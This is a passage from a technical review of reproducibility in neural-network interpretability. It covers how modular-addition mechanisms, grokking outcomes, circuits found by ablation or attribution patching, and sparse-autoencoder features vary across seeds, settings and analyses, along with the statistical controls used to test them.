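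The neuron's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so half of the mismatches look like matches and the network needs more neurons to catch them. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value after training should make every mismatch register and improve the network, even though it never trained that way. When Stander and colleagues tried this, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell by more than half. Reversing the signs for both shuffles also did no harm, as expected, while reversing them for only one reduced accuracy to zero.

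They did find the correlation that Chughtai and colleagues had reported between the logits and the trace. They also proved that a network counting shared cosets would produce that correlation without multiplying any matrices. They found no sign of the matrices or of the multiplication, except in the even-or-odd case, where each matrix is a single number. Retraining couldn't have resolved this disagreement, because both accounts predict the correlation in every new network. The swap of activation functions was more useful because only the coset account predicted the result. (Other researchers have since approached the question through proofs about networks trained on group operations.)

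### How the level of description changes the answer

The clock, pizza and coset algorithms may be versions of one strategy, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, each remainder narrows the candidates to a coset, and only 10 is in both.

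A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart are neighbors, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 50 responds next most strongly to 42 and 58, then to 34 and 66. Another frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer lies where the groups overlap. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern.

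The networks tested had one to four layers and varied in width, seed and modulus. In the first layer, one sine wave in $a$ plus one in $b$ described nearly every neuron. With modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, the frequencies that produce them appeared more often than others.

This is broad evidence that the sine waves recur. The claim about cosets is harder to test separately, because any neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies the definition of an approximate coset, as noted in the paper's own appendix. The paper's experiments did not include groups between modular addition and full permutations, so the idea that one strategy covers all groups is still a conjecture.

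Whether the mechanism comes back after retraining depends on how much detail the description includes. The exact set of representations changes from seed to seed. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the way a network combines its two inputs changed with attention and width. Sine-wave neurons appeared in every architecture that McCracken and colleagues tried. Every successful network, by definition, outputs the right sum. McCracken and colleagues suggest that earlier papers disagreed partly because they described different levels. They borrow the idea of levels from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and how the hardware carries out that method.

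A more general description covers more networks but gives less detail about each one. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem, for example, doesn't specify a particular network's frequencies, which a researcher needs to know to disable addition in that network. It also doesn't specify whether the network uses the pizza algorithm, which a researcher needs to know to predict which sums will fail if one of the network's circles is damaged.

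Even the middle level is in dispute. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, re-examines the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released. The researchers grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and plotted their inputs. Both networks produced the same flat disc, the shape that comes from averaging two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Architecture still made some difference, since a network that received the two embeddings side by side produced a doughnut shape.

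The disc is good evidence against the original account of the clock, in which attention has already added the angles before the MLP begins. But it doesn't remove the gap between 99 and 33 percent on the similarity measure, which Zhong and colleagues calculated across the whole network. Two networks can have representations of the same shape at one stage and still behave differently by the end. Whether they count as different algorithms depends partly on how one defines "different".

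### When one seed gives two outcomes

The networks in all these comparisons had learned the task. In the July 2026 preprint *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani measured how often that happens in a language model with only 11,856 parameters. The tasks were small sums written as text, such as "7+5=" with the answer 2 for addition modulo 10. A run counted as a success if its best accuracy on unseen inputs reached 70 percent. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed determined which examples the model trained on and in what order.

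Ootani first varied the number of processor threads. A program can split a long sum among several threads and then add up their partial results. With exact arithmetic the grouping would make no difference, but computers round after each step. In double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a difference in the last digit can grow.

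Ootani trained the model from 300 seeds with one thread and again with four. It succeeded 74 times with one thread and 81 times with four, but 49 seeds changed outcome, 28 from failure to success and 21 from success to failure. One seed went from 80 percent accuracy to zero. Going from four threads to sixteen changed nothing, because the additions already happened in the same order. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, while the number of successes went from 86 to 85.

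Neither change detectably affected the overall success rate. The 95 percent confidence intervals rule out effects larger than about 7 percentage points for the threads and about 10 for the device.

When only the thread count changed, Ootani saw 49 mismatches in 300 between the two runs of each seed. Independent runs with success rates of 25 and 27 percent would give about 115, so the seed still had a lot of influence. The device comparison gave 19 mismatches in 100, not far below the 25 or so expected from independent runs. Reusing a published seed on different hardware may therefore reproduce the original outcome only a little more often than using a new seed.

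Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training, had a much larger effect. The success rate was 20 percent without it, 27 percent at a setting of 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The preprint reports ten seeds for each setting, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 27 percent. That figure may come from the thread experiment, where 81 of 300 runs succeeded, which is exactly 27 percent. The rise to 90 percent and the fall to zero are large enough to show an effect despite this discrepancy. The model's success rate at learning addition therefore can't be given without stating the weight decay.

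Ootani also describes three striking conclusions from the project's own early results that later turned out to be wrong:

- A harder task, $(ab+cd)$ modulo 10, seemed to be beyond the model, which failed in all ten runs when it trained on about 8 percent of the possible inputs. With 40 percent it succeeded in five runs out of five.
- Changing the thread count seemed to cut the success rate from 95 to 55 percent.
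- Using a GPU seemed to cut it from 95 to 45 percent.

The last two effects disappeared when Ootani compared the same seeds under both conditions. The preprint calls all three single-run stories, although a rate of 95 percent can't come from one run and the first conclusion was based on ten failures. Ten more seeds would probably have failed in that first case too, because they would also have had too little training data. Extra seeds protect against an unlucky draw, but not against a bad setting that every run shares.

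The circle from the textbook account did not appear in this model. Ootani trained 42 networks on each of two moduli and found almost no relation between the periodicity of their digit embeddings and their performance on unseen sums. The scores of the right answers were more periodic in the successful networks, but Ootani says this is partly true by definition, because the right answers repeat.

This is weak evidence against Nanda and colleagues' findings. They trained their model from scratch, with 128-dimensional embeddings for 113 numbers. Ootani started from a model trained on web text and used 16-dimensional embeddings for at most ten digits. Ootani also did not work out the algorithm that the successful networks use, so the flips show whether the model learns the task, but not whether it learns it the same way each time.

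The study, by a single author, tests one toy architecture on moduli only up to 10, using one kind of CPU and one GPU. Ootani leaves open whether larger networks are less sensitive to rounding. The scripts and the results for each seed are public, so others can check the counts.

### What a number of runs can establish

Suppose that a training setup produces a given mechanism with some true probability $q$, and that it turned up in all $n$ runs. The chance of that is $q^n$. To find the lowest rate that still fits the result at the 95 percent level, set this chance to 5 percent and solve:

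$$q^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the exact one-sided lower bound. Below it, a perfect record would be less than 5 percent likely.

| Result | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 50 of 50 | 94% |
| 100 of 100 | 97% |

A mechanism found in the only model trained could appear in as few as 5 percent of trainings, at a one-sided confidence level of 95 percent. If it appears in all of ten runs, the lower bound on its true rate rises to 74 percent, but one failure among the ten reduces that bound to 61 percent. Showing that the rate is at least 95 percent takes 59 successes in a row.

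The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how often an outcome occurs when no run has shown it. None of the 50 shuffle networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the six-dimensional representation, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 percent. They also trained four seeds for each combination of group and architecture. If all four agree, the lower limit on the true rate is only 47 percent, although agreement across seven groups makes the general pattern more believable than the result for any one combination. Stander and colleagues found neurons for the even-or-odd calculation in all 128 of their five-object networks, which puts the rate above 97 percent for that setup.

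These bounds assume that the runs are independent and share the same settings. Finding the clock algorithm in fifty networks of one width does not show what a wider network would learn. The bounds also fail if a researcher trains several networks and reports only the one with the cleanest circuit. Finally, they assume that each verdict is correct. If the test can't distinguish a coset circuit from matrix multiplication, even a hundred positive results won't show which of the two the networks learned.

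Comparing two training conditions requires a different design, pairing by seed, which runs the same seeds under both conditions so that each pair shares its data split, batch order and, where possible, initial weights. Seeds that succeed under both conditions or fail under both don't help show which is better, so the test uses only the seeds whose outcome changed. If the thread count had no effect on the success rate, each of the 49 seeds that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 21 would then occur about 39 percent of the time, so Ootani had no reason to think that four threads were better.

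Pairing also saves computing time. Ootani's 300 pairs measured the effect of the thread count about as precisely as 700 unpaired runs per condition would have. The gain was much smaller for the change of device, where 100 pairs were about as precise as 130 unpaired runs per condition, because results from the same seed were less correlated between the CPU and the GPU than between thread counts. The gain may disappear when the comparison changes the network. Two networks of different widths need different numbers of initial weights, so the same seed can give them the same training examples but not the same initial weights.

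## Whether the same model yields the same explanation twice

Researchers can reliably compare mechanisms across training runs only if their analysis is repeatable. If analyzing the same network twice can produce two different circuits, then a difference between the circuits found in two networks may come from the analysis rather than from training.

Repeated analyses may disagree because they are noisy, in which case more data or a better method should make them agree. They may also disagree because several explanations fit the network equally well, and then more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to one value, and interpretability researchers have borrowed the word for explanations.

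### Every explanation of a very small network

GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to check them all, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

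There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates:

| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ OR $b$ | NOT ($a$ AND $b$) | $a$ AND NOT $b$ | $b$ AND NOT $a$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joining the third and fourth columns with AND gives XOR, and so does joining the fifth and sixth with OR. The two methods have different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

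Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits by running every subset of the network on its own, and found 85 that still got every answer right. For each circuit, they then listed the logic gates that each neuron could represent. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, or about 536 each.

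They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from the two recipes and looking for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced those neurons' values with values from another input, made the corresponding change in the recipe and checked whether the network and the recipe gave the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the outputs agree. The search found 159 ways to place a recipe in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each recipe.

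Adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit, and the same recipe in different neurons counts as a different explanation, so these totals don't mean the network contains thousands of separate mechanisms. But the two recipes are different algorithms, and a strict causal test gave no basis for choosing between them.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

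Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. If it predicts what a network will do and helps engineers change the network, they may not care that another explanation would have worked too. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

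This reply is good as long as the competing explanations agree on whatever one wants to use them for, and in neural networks they often won't. Each of the 85 XOR circuits works with the rest of the network deleted. An engineer who disabled part of one circuit to stop the network from computing XOR might find that another circuit still computed it. This happens in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the name movers are knocked out.

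*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, calls it overdetermination when several pathways are each enough to produce the same behavior. It proposes using a wider range of interventions, since different pathways may respond differently to some of them. Probes also suffer from underspecification, which means that many classifiers fit the same activations. Restricting which classifiers count as explanations helps with this. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting the whole set.

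### How the ablation changes the score

With a real language model, researchers usually propose one circuit and measure its faithfulness by ablation. Anyone who does this has to make six choices:

1. How finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons.
2. Whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node removes a component's whole output, while ablating an edge removes only what it sends to one later component.
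3. What to put in place of the original activation: zero, an average, a value from another prompt or random noise.
4. Whether to ablate at every token position or only at some.
5. Whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one.
6. Whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a graph of heads and the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating heads. This left all the connections among the circuit's 26 heads working, including those not in their graph. When other researchers also ablated those missing connections, the circuit's logit difference in favor of "Mary" rose to an average of nearly 150 percent of GPT-2 small's.

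The published 87 percent also depended on how many sentences went into the replacement averages. Averaging about four sentences reproduced it, and averaging more raised the score, possibly because an average over only a few sentences still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers.

The docstring circuit was even more sensitive to the test method. It belongs to a two-layer transformer without MLPs that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. When researchers ignored token positions, the circuit's top choice was right 58 percent of the time, close to the full model's 56 percent. The circuit's description specifies the positions at which each connection matters, and the score fell sharply when researchers took these into account. Using average activations instead of values from other prompts greatly raised the score of the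 version defined by edges.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher claims that certain edges matter at certain positions, the test should ablate all the other edges and positions. The replacement value has no single right answer, because it changes what the circuit has to explain. Replacing activations with zero destroys all their information, including that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only which name it should be. Neither test gives the wrong circuit for IOI, but a circuit that passes with zeros must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, which a circuit that passes with averages can leave out.

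Mixing zero ablation with ablation that uses values from other inputs can make a good method look bad. Researchers tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on small transformers whose weights they had compiled from a known program, so they knew the right answer. They defined the reference circuits by zero ablation, but the methods used values from other inputs, and the results were rather weak. When the ablations matched, all three methods recovered the reference circuits perfectly.

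### Circuits from resampled data

Automatic methods make it easy to repeat an analysis hundreds of times. Many of them use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching an edge without actually doing it. If $a_e(x)$ is the activation that passes along edge $e$ on a clean prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the corrupted prompt, the estimate is

$$\text{score}(e) \approx \big(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e},$$

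where $m$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The gradient gives the change in $m$ per unit of activation, so a few passes through the model are enough to score every edge. The program averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset. A bootstrap sample is the same size as the original dataset, but its prompts are drawn at random with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", where the model must complete a range of years with a later one.

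The overlap between two circuits was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets of edges. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges each would mean about 72 edges in common.

One cause is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the researchers also calculated the effects exactly, by patching, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often around half the mean. With edge attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging helps a lot. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10 percent of the mean. But each edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so a small change in score can add or remove an edge close to the cutoff.

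The settings made a larger difference than the data. On the greater-than task, one configuration gave a circuit of 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and another gave a circuit of 10. The configurations differed only in whether the program combined scores by sum or median and whether it patched in an average or another prompt's value. Both circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on about 20 percent of inputs, so they were equally faithful by that measure, but they shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

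On IOI, different settings again gave circuits with little overlap in the same Llama model. These circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69 percent of inputs. The low overlap is less worrying than it looks, because there is little reason to expect circuits to match when none of them explains the behavior well.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. But a fixed threshold has a weakness, because some lists of components would overlap heavily by chance.

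### What counts as the same circuit

Sheng and Fu (2026) encountered this problem in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with 8 layers of 128 heads to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. When they extracted circuits twice from the same network and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections, the Jaccard index was 0.78 to 0.80. In a network with 75 percent of its weights held at zero, random lists of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77, about the overlap expected between two random picks of ten from eleven or twelve candidates. The order of the groups agreed better than chance, but the overlap alone was little evidence of reproducibility.

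When Sheng and Fu compared the most important attention heads in an ordinary network and a sparse one, most of the overlap came from how their program broke ties. They counted how many of the circuit's connections ran through each head and listed the top ten heads for each network. The average Jaccard index was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten, which would suggest that the networks share much of their mechanism. But many heads had equal counts, and the program chose the tied heads that came first in its list. Because both networks number their heads in the same way, the same early heads filled both top tens. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged.

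An abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* on Hugging Face, dated July 21, 2026, still lists the set of selected heads among the summaries that "stay stable", but the later text qualifies this. A separate analysis, which scored individual weights and had no ties at the cutoff, found an overlap of 0.006, compared with 0.005 for random heads.

Circuit size was more reproducible. Sheng and Fu compared networks from three training conditions, and repeated extractions always ranked the conditions in the same order by circuit size. They point out that a consistent ranking doesn't show that the extractions found the same components. They advise reporting the extraction rule, the threshold, the tie-breaking method and a random baseline with any claim that two circuits match.

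### Which kinds of variation can be reduced

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variation: between data samples, between phrasings of a task and between individual prompts.

They were able to reduce the first with a better scoring formula. A popular refinement of edge attribution patching moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ small steps and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies this average by the total change in activation:

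$$\big(a^K - a^0\big)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation and $g_k$ the gradient at step $k$. The trouble is that an activation may change quickly in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu and colleagues multiply each gradient by the change in its own step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. The output changes by 1.8, which is what the new formula gives, while the old one gives 1. In tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, each with four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with the new formula overlapped at least as much as those found with the old one and were about as faithful.

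The circuits still varied with the phrasing of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and the circuits fell into groups by template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they formed two main groups with almost no overlap between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, so a circuit averaged over several templates may not describe what the model does on any of them.

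This seems to conflict with the bootstrap study. Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, compared with 0.561 for resampling. But they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, on which Wu and colleagues saw the clear split, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks. Méloux and colleagues also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. Wu and colleagues also saw circuits group by template on IOI and greater-than, so the missing task can't fully explain the conflict.

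The variation between individual prompts is mostly harmless. For a single prompt, Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

where $Q$ is how far the output measure moves when the input changes from corrupted to clean. If the model's value is 0.5 and the circuit misses it by 0.05, $U$ is 0.1. If the model's value is only 0.01, the same miss gives 5. On one subject-verb prompt, $U$ was 0.27 with 31 edges and then rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Across prompts, the highest values of $U$ tended to come with a tiny $Q_{\text{model}}$, and on those prompts the actual gap between circuit and model was usually small.

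The IOI circuit kept over 10,000 percent of the logit difference on some sentences, probably because the full model's logit difference on those sentences was close to zero. This is a reason to divide the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average, as Wang and colleagues did to get their 87 percent, because a few such sentences then have little effect on the result.

Some researchers deal with the remaining variation by keeping only what recurs across many analyses. In *CIRCUS* (2026), Parekh starts from an attribution graph, which shows how strongly learned features in a model affect one another on a single prompt. To get a readable circuit, researchers prune the graph with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. Parekh pruned each graph with nine combinations of thresholds and scored each edge by the share of the nine circuits that contained it. On Gemma-2-2B and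 Llama-3.2-1B, the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was about a third. The edges present in all nine formed a circuit about 40 times smaller than all the edges combined, but accounted for 81 percent of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89 percent in Llama.

Parekh paired loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds, and vice versa, because if each combination were stricter than the last, the consensus would be the strictest circuit. Every circuit came from the same graph, prompt and attribution method, so the scores measure only how robust an edge is to these thresholds.

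*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that runs a circuit discovery algorithm on 1,000 subsamples of the data and leaves out any neuron on which the results are split. The resulting circuits were smaller and more accurate than those from a simple majority vote.

Neither approach can catch a mistake that every run repeats. For example, if every run breaks ties by position in a list, the runs will agree, and adding more votes won't remove the error.

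### Features that depend on the seed

Circuits made of heads or neurons are hard to read when each component does several jobs. Many researchers therefore first train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$:

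$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent or feature. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. TopK, a newer design, drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

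The language model stays fixed, but the SAE has its own random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the effect of these weights by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

The latents come in no particular order, so number 500 in one SAE has nothing to do with number 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose compared the directions of the latents by their cosine similarity:

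$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total similarity. Every latent has one direction for reading from the activations (the encoder) and another for writing back (the decoder), so they ran the matching twice, once for each direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

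SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 percent of their latents when each had about 32,000 latents on one MLP of Pythia-160M, and 30 percent when each had 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs increased the proportion of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and Paulo and Belrose scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. Shared latents scored higher on average. But one latent with almost no counterpart in the second SAE responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. A researcher who finds no latent for a concept therefore can't conclude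 that the model lacks the concept, because an SAE trained with another seed might have a latent for it.

The share of matching features depends heavily on the kind of SAE. Agreement fell with SAE size and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found over 90 percent agreement between smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2. Reusing a seed can also create agreement. Another team had matched features between neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that those SAEs had all started from the same seed. They think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

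Counting shared latents can also exaggerate the disagreement. Rotating two perpendicular directions in a plane by 60 degrees gives a new pair that describes the same plane. The best pairing of old and new directions has a similarity of 0.5 for each, so neither counts as shared. Two SAEs could likewise capture the same information but divide it up differently. A researcher could then remove that information with either SAE, as long as they removed the whole plane. A claim that one latent is "the" feature for a concept would be much harder to defend.

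Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a full list of what the model uses. This is close to the pragmatic reply about circuits and has the same weakness. It supports using a feature that demonstrably predicts or changes a behavior, but it doesn't support drawing conclusions from a feature's absence.

### Analyzing networks that have learned nothing

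A result can be repeatable and still come from the method instead of the model. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, one test in twenty comes out positive by chance.

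An untrained network is the equivalent of a dead salmon in interpretability. The paper takes BERT, an older language model from Google, gives it random weights and trains probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes do clearly better than guessing because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. A probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

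Comparing a probe with guessing is therefore the wrong control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares it with probes on $B$ randomly reinitialized copies of the network instead, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}.$$

If seven of 100 copies match the real network, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none match, it is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty copies are the practical minimum, because the smallest possible p-value is then 0.048.

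On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the 100 random copies, although the later layers came closer. On a second task, labeling words by part of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words, so finding it with a probe doesn't show that the network computed it.

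Other methods have similar problems. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs produce apparently interpretable features on randomly initialized transformers. A readable description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the feature in training. The input text is itself structured, and an SAE may pick up some of that structure even when the model's weights are random.

Random weights are one of several possible controls. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe is flexible enough to fit anything. Reinitializing a single block shows whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained checkpoint shows whether the effect appeared before the model could do the task. These controls take little compute, and several need no retraining of the model.

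The natural comparison for a circuit is with other circuits in the same trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names Shi and colleagues (2024) as the closest existing example of such tests. The procedure is again to draw 100 random circuits, measure the faithfulness of each and count how many do at least as well as the proposed one. It is hard to decide which random circuits make a fair comparison. A random set of the same number of heads is usually easy to beat, because it may not even connect the names in a sentence to the output. Sheng and Fu set a harder test by matching some of their random controls for size, layer and type of component.

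They also ablated the highest-ranked individual weights, which in 16 of 18 cases did more damage than the average ablation of matched random weights. Parekh copied the consensus circuit's activations from one prompt into another and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average movement was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that appeared in at least one pruned circuit. Nodes matched to the consensus by estimated influence moved the output only 1.6. This is oddly lower than the figure for random nodes, and suggests that estimated influence was a poor guide to the effect of patching.

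Passing this kind of test rules out the possibility that almost any circuit of that size would have done as well, but it doesn't show that the circuit is unique. All 85 circuits in the XOR network reproduce its behavior perfectly, and any of them would do well compared with a random subset of the same neurons.

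## Whether a finding on one task holds for other inputs and tasks

Comparing a circuit with random ones shows whether it does better than chance, but usually only on the kind of prompt used to find it. Calling it "the IOI circuit" also implies that it accounts for the difficult sentences, still works when the wording changes, and has something to do with indirect objects in particular. A circuit can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

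### The worst inputs for a circuit

Looking for the difficult sentences, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. They took the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits, drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts for each, and ran every combination. Everything outside the circuit received its activations from the corrupted prompt. They then compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit, using the KL divergence:

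$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the circuit and the model give exactly the same probabilities. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7 percent.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
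| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit did worst on IOI sentences that were often about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso guess that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active only when the object is romantic. The dataset has eight objects, so averaging over all of them makes a failure on one or two look smaller. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it, so something outside the circuit must also carry parameter names.

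The greater-than circuit held up much better. Its top choice matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. Most of these paired a late year, such as 94, in the clean prompt with 01 in the corrupted one. A large divergence is expected there, because very few two-digit numbers are larger than 94 and nearly all are larger than 01.

The IOI circuit's mean KL divergence of 5.15 is also poor, even though the circuit keeps 87 percent of the logit difference. The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, while the logit difference compares only two names. Some of the divergence probably also comes from a harsher replacement, since the corrupted sentences usually had a different place and object, whereas the original pairs differed only in the names.

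Random sampling can put a limit on how common bad cases are, but it can't find the true worst case. Drawing 1,282 independent inputs and taking the sample's 96th percentile gives an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentile points takes 31,236 independent inputs, and one input in a thousand could still be arbitrarily bad. The million pairs in this study reuse the same 1,000 inputs, so the researchers conservatively count them as 1,000 independent draws.

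### Inputs that the model gets wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences. Reproducing all of these errors rather than none would change a circuit's overall agreement with the model by less than one percentage point. The researchers therefore scored the errors separately, crediting a circuit only when it gave the same wrong answer as the model.

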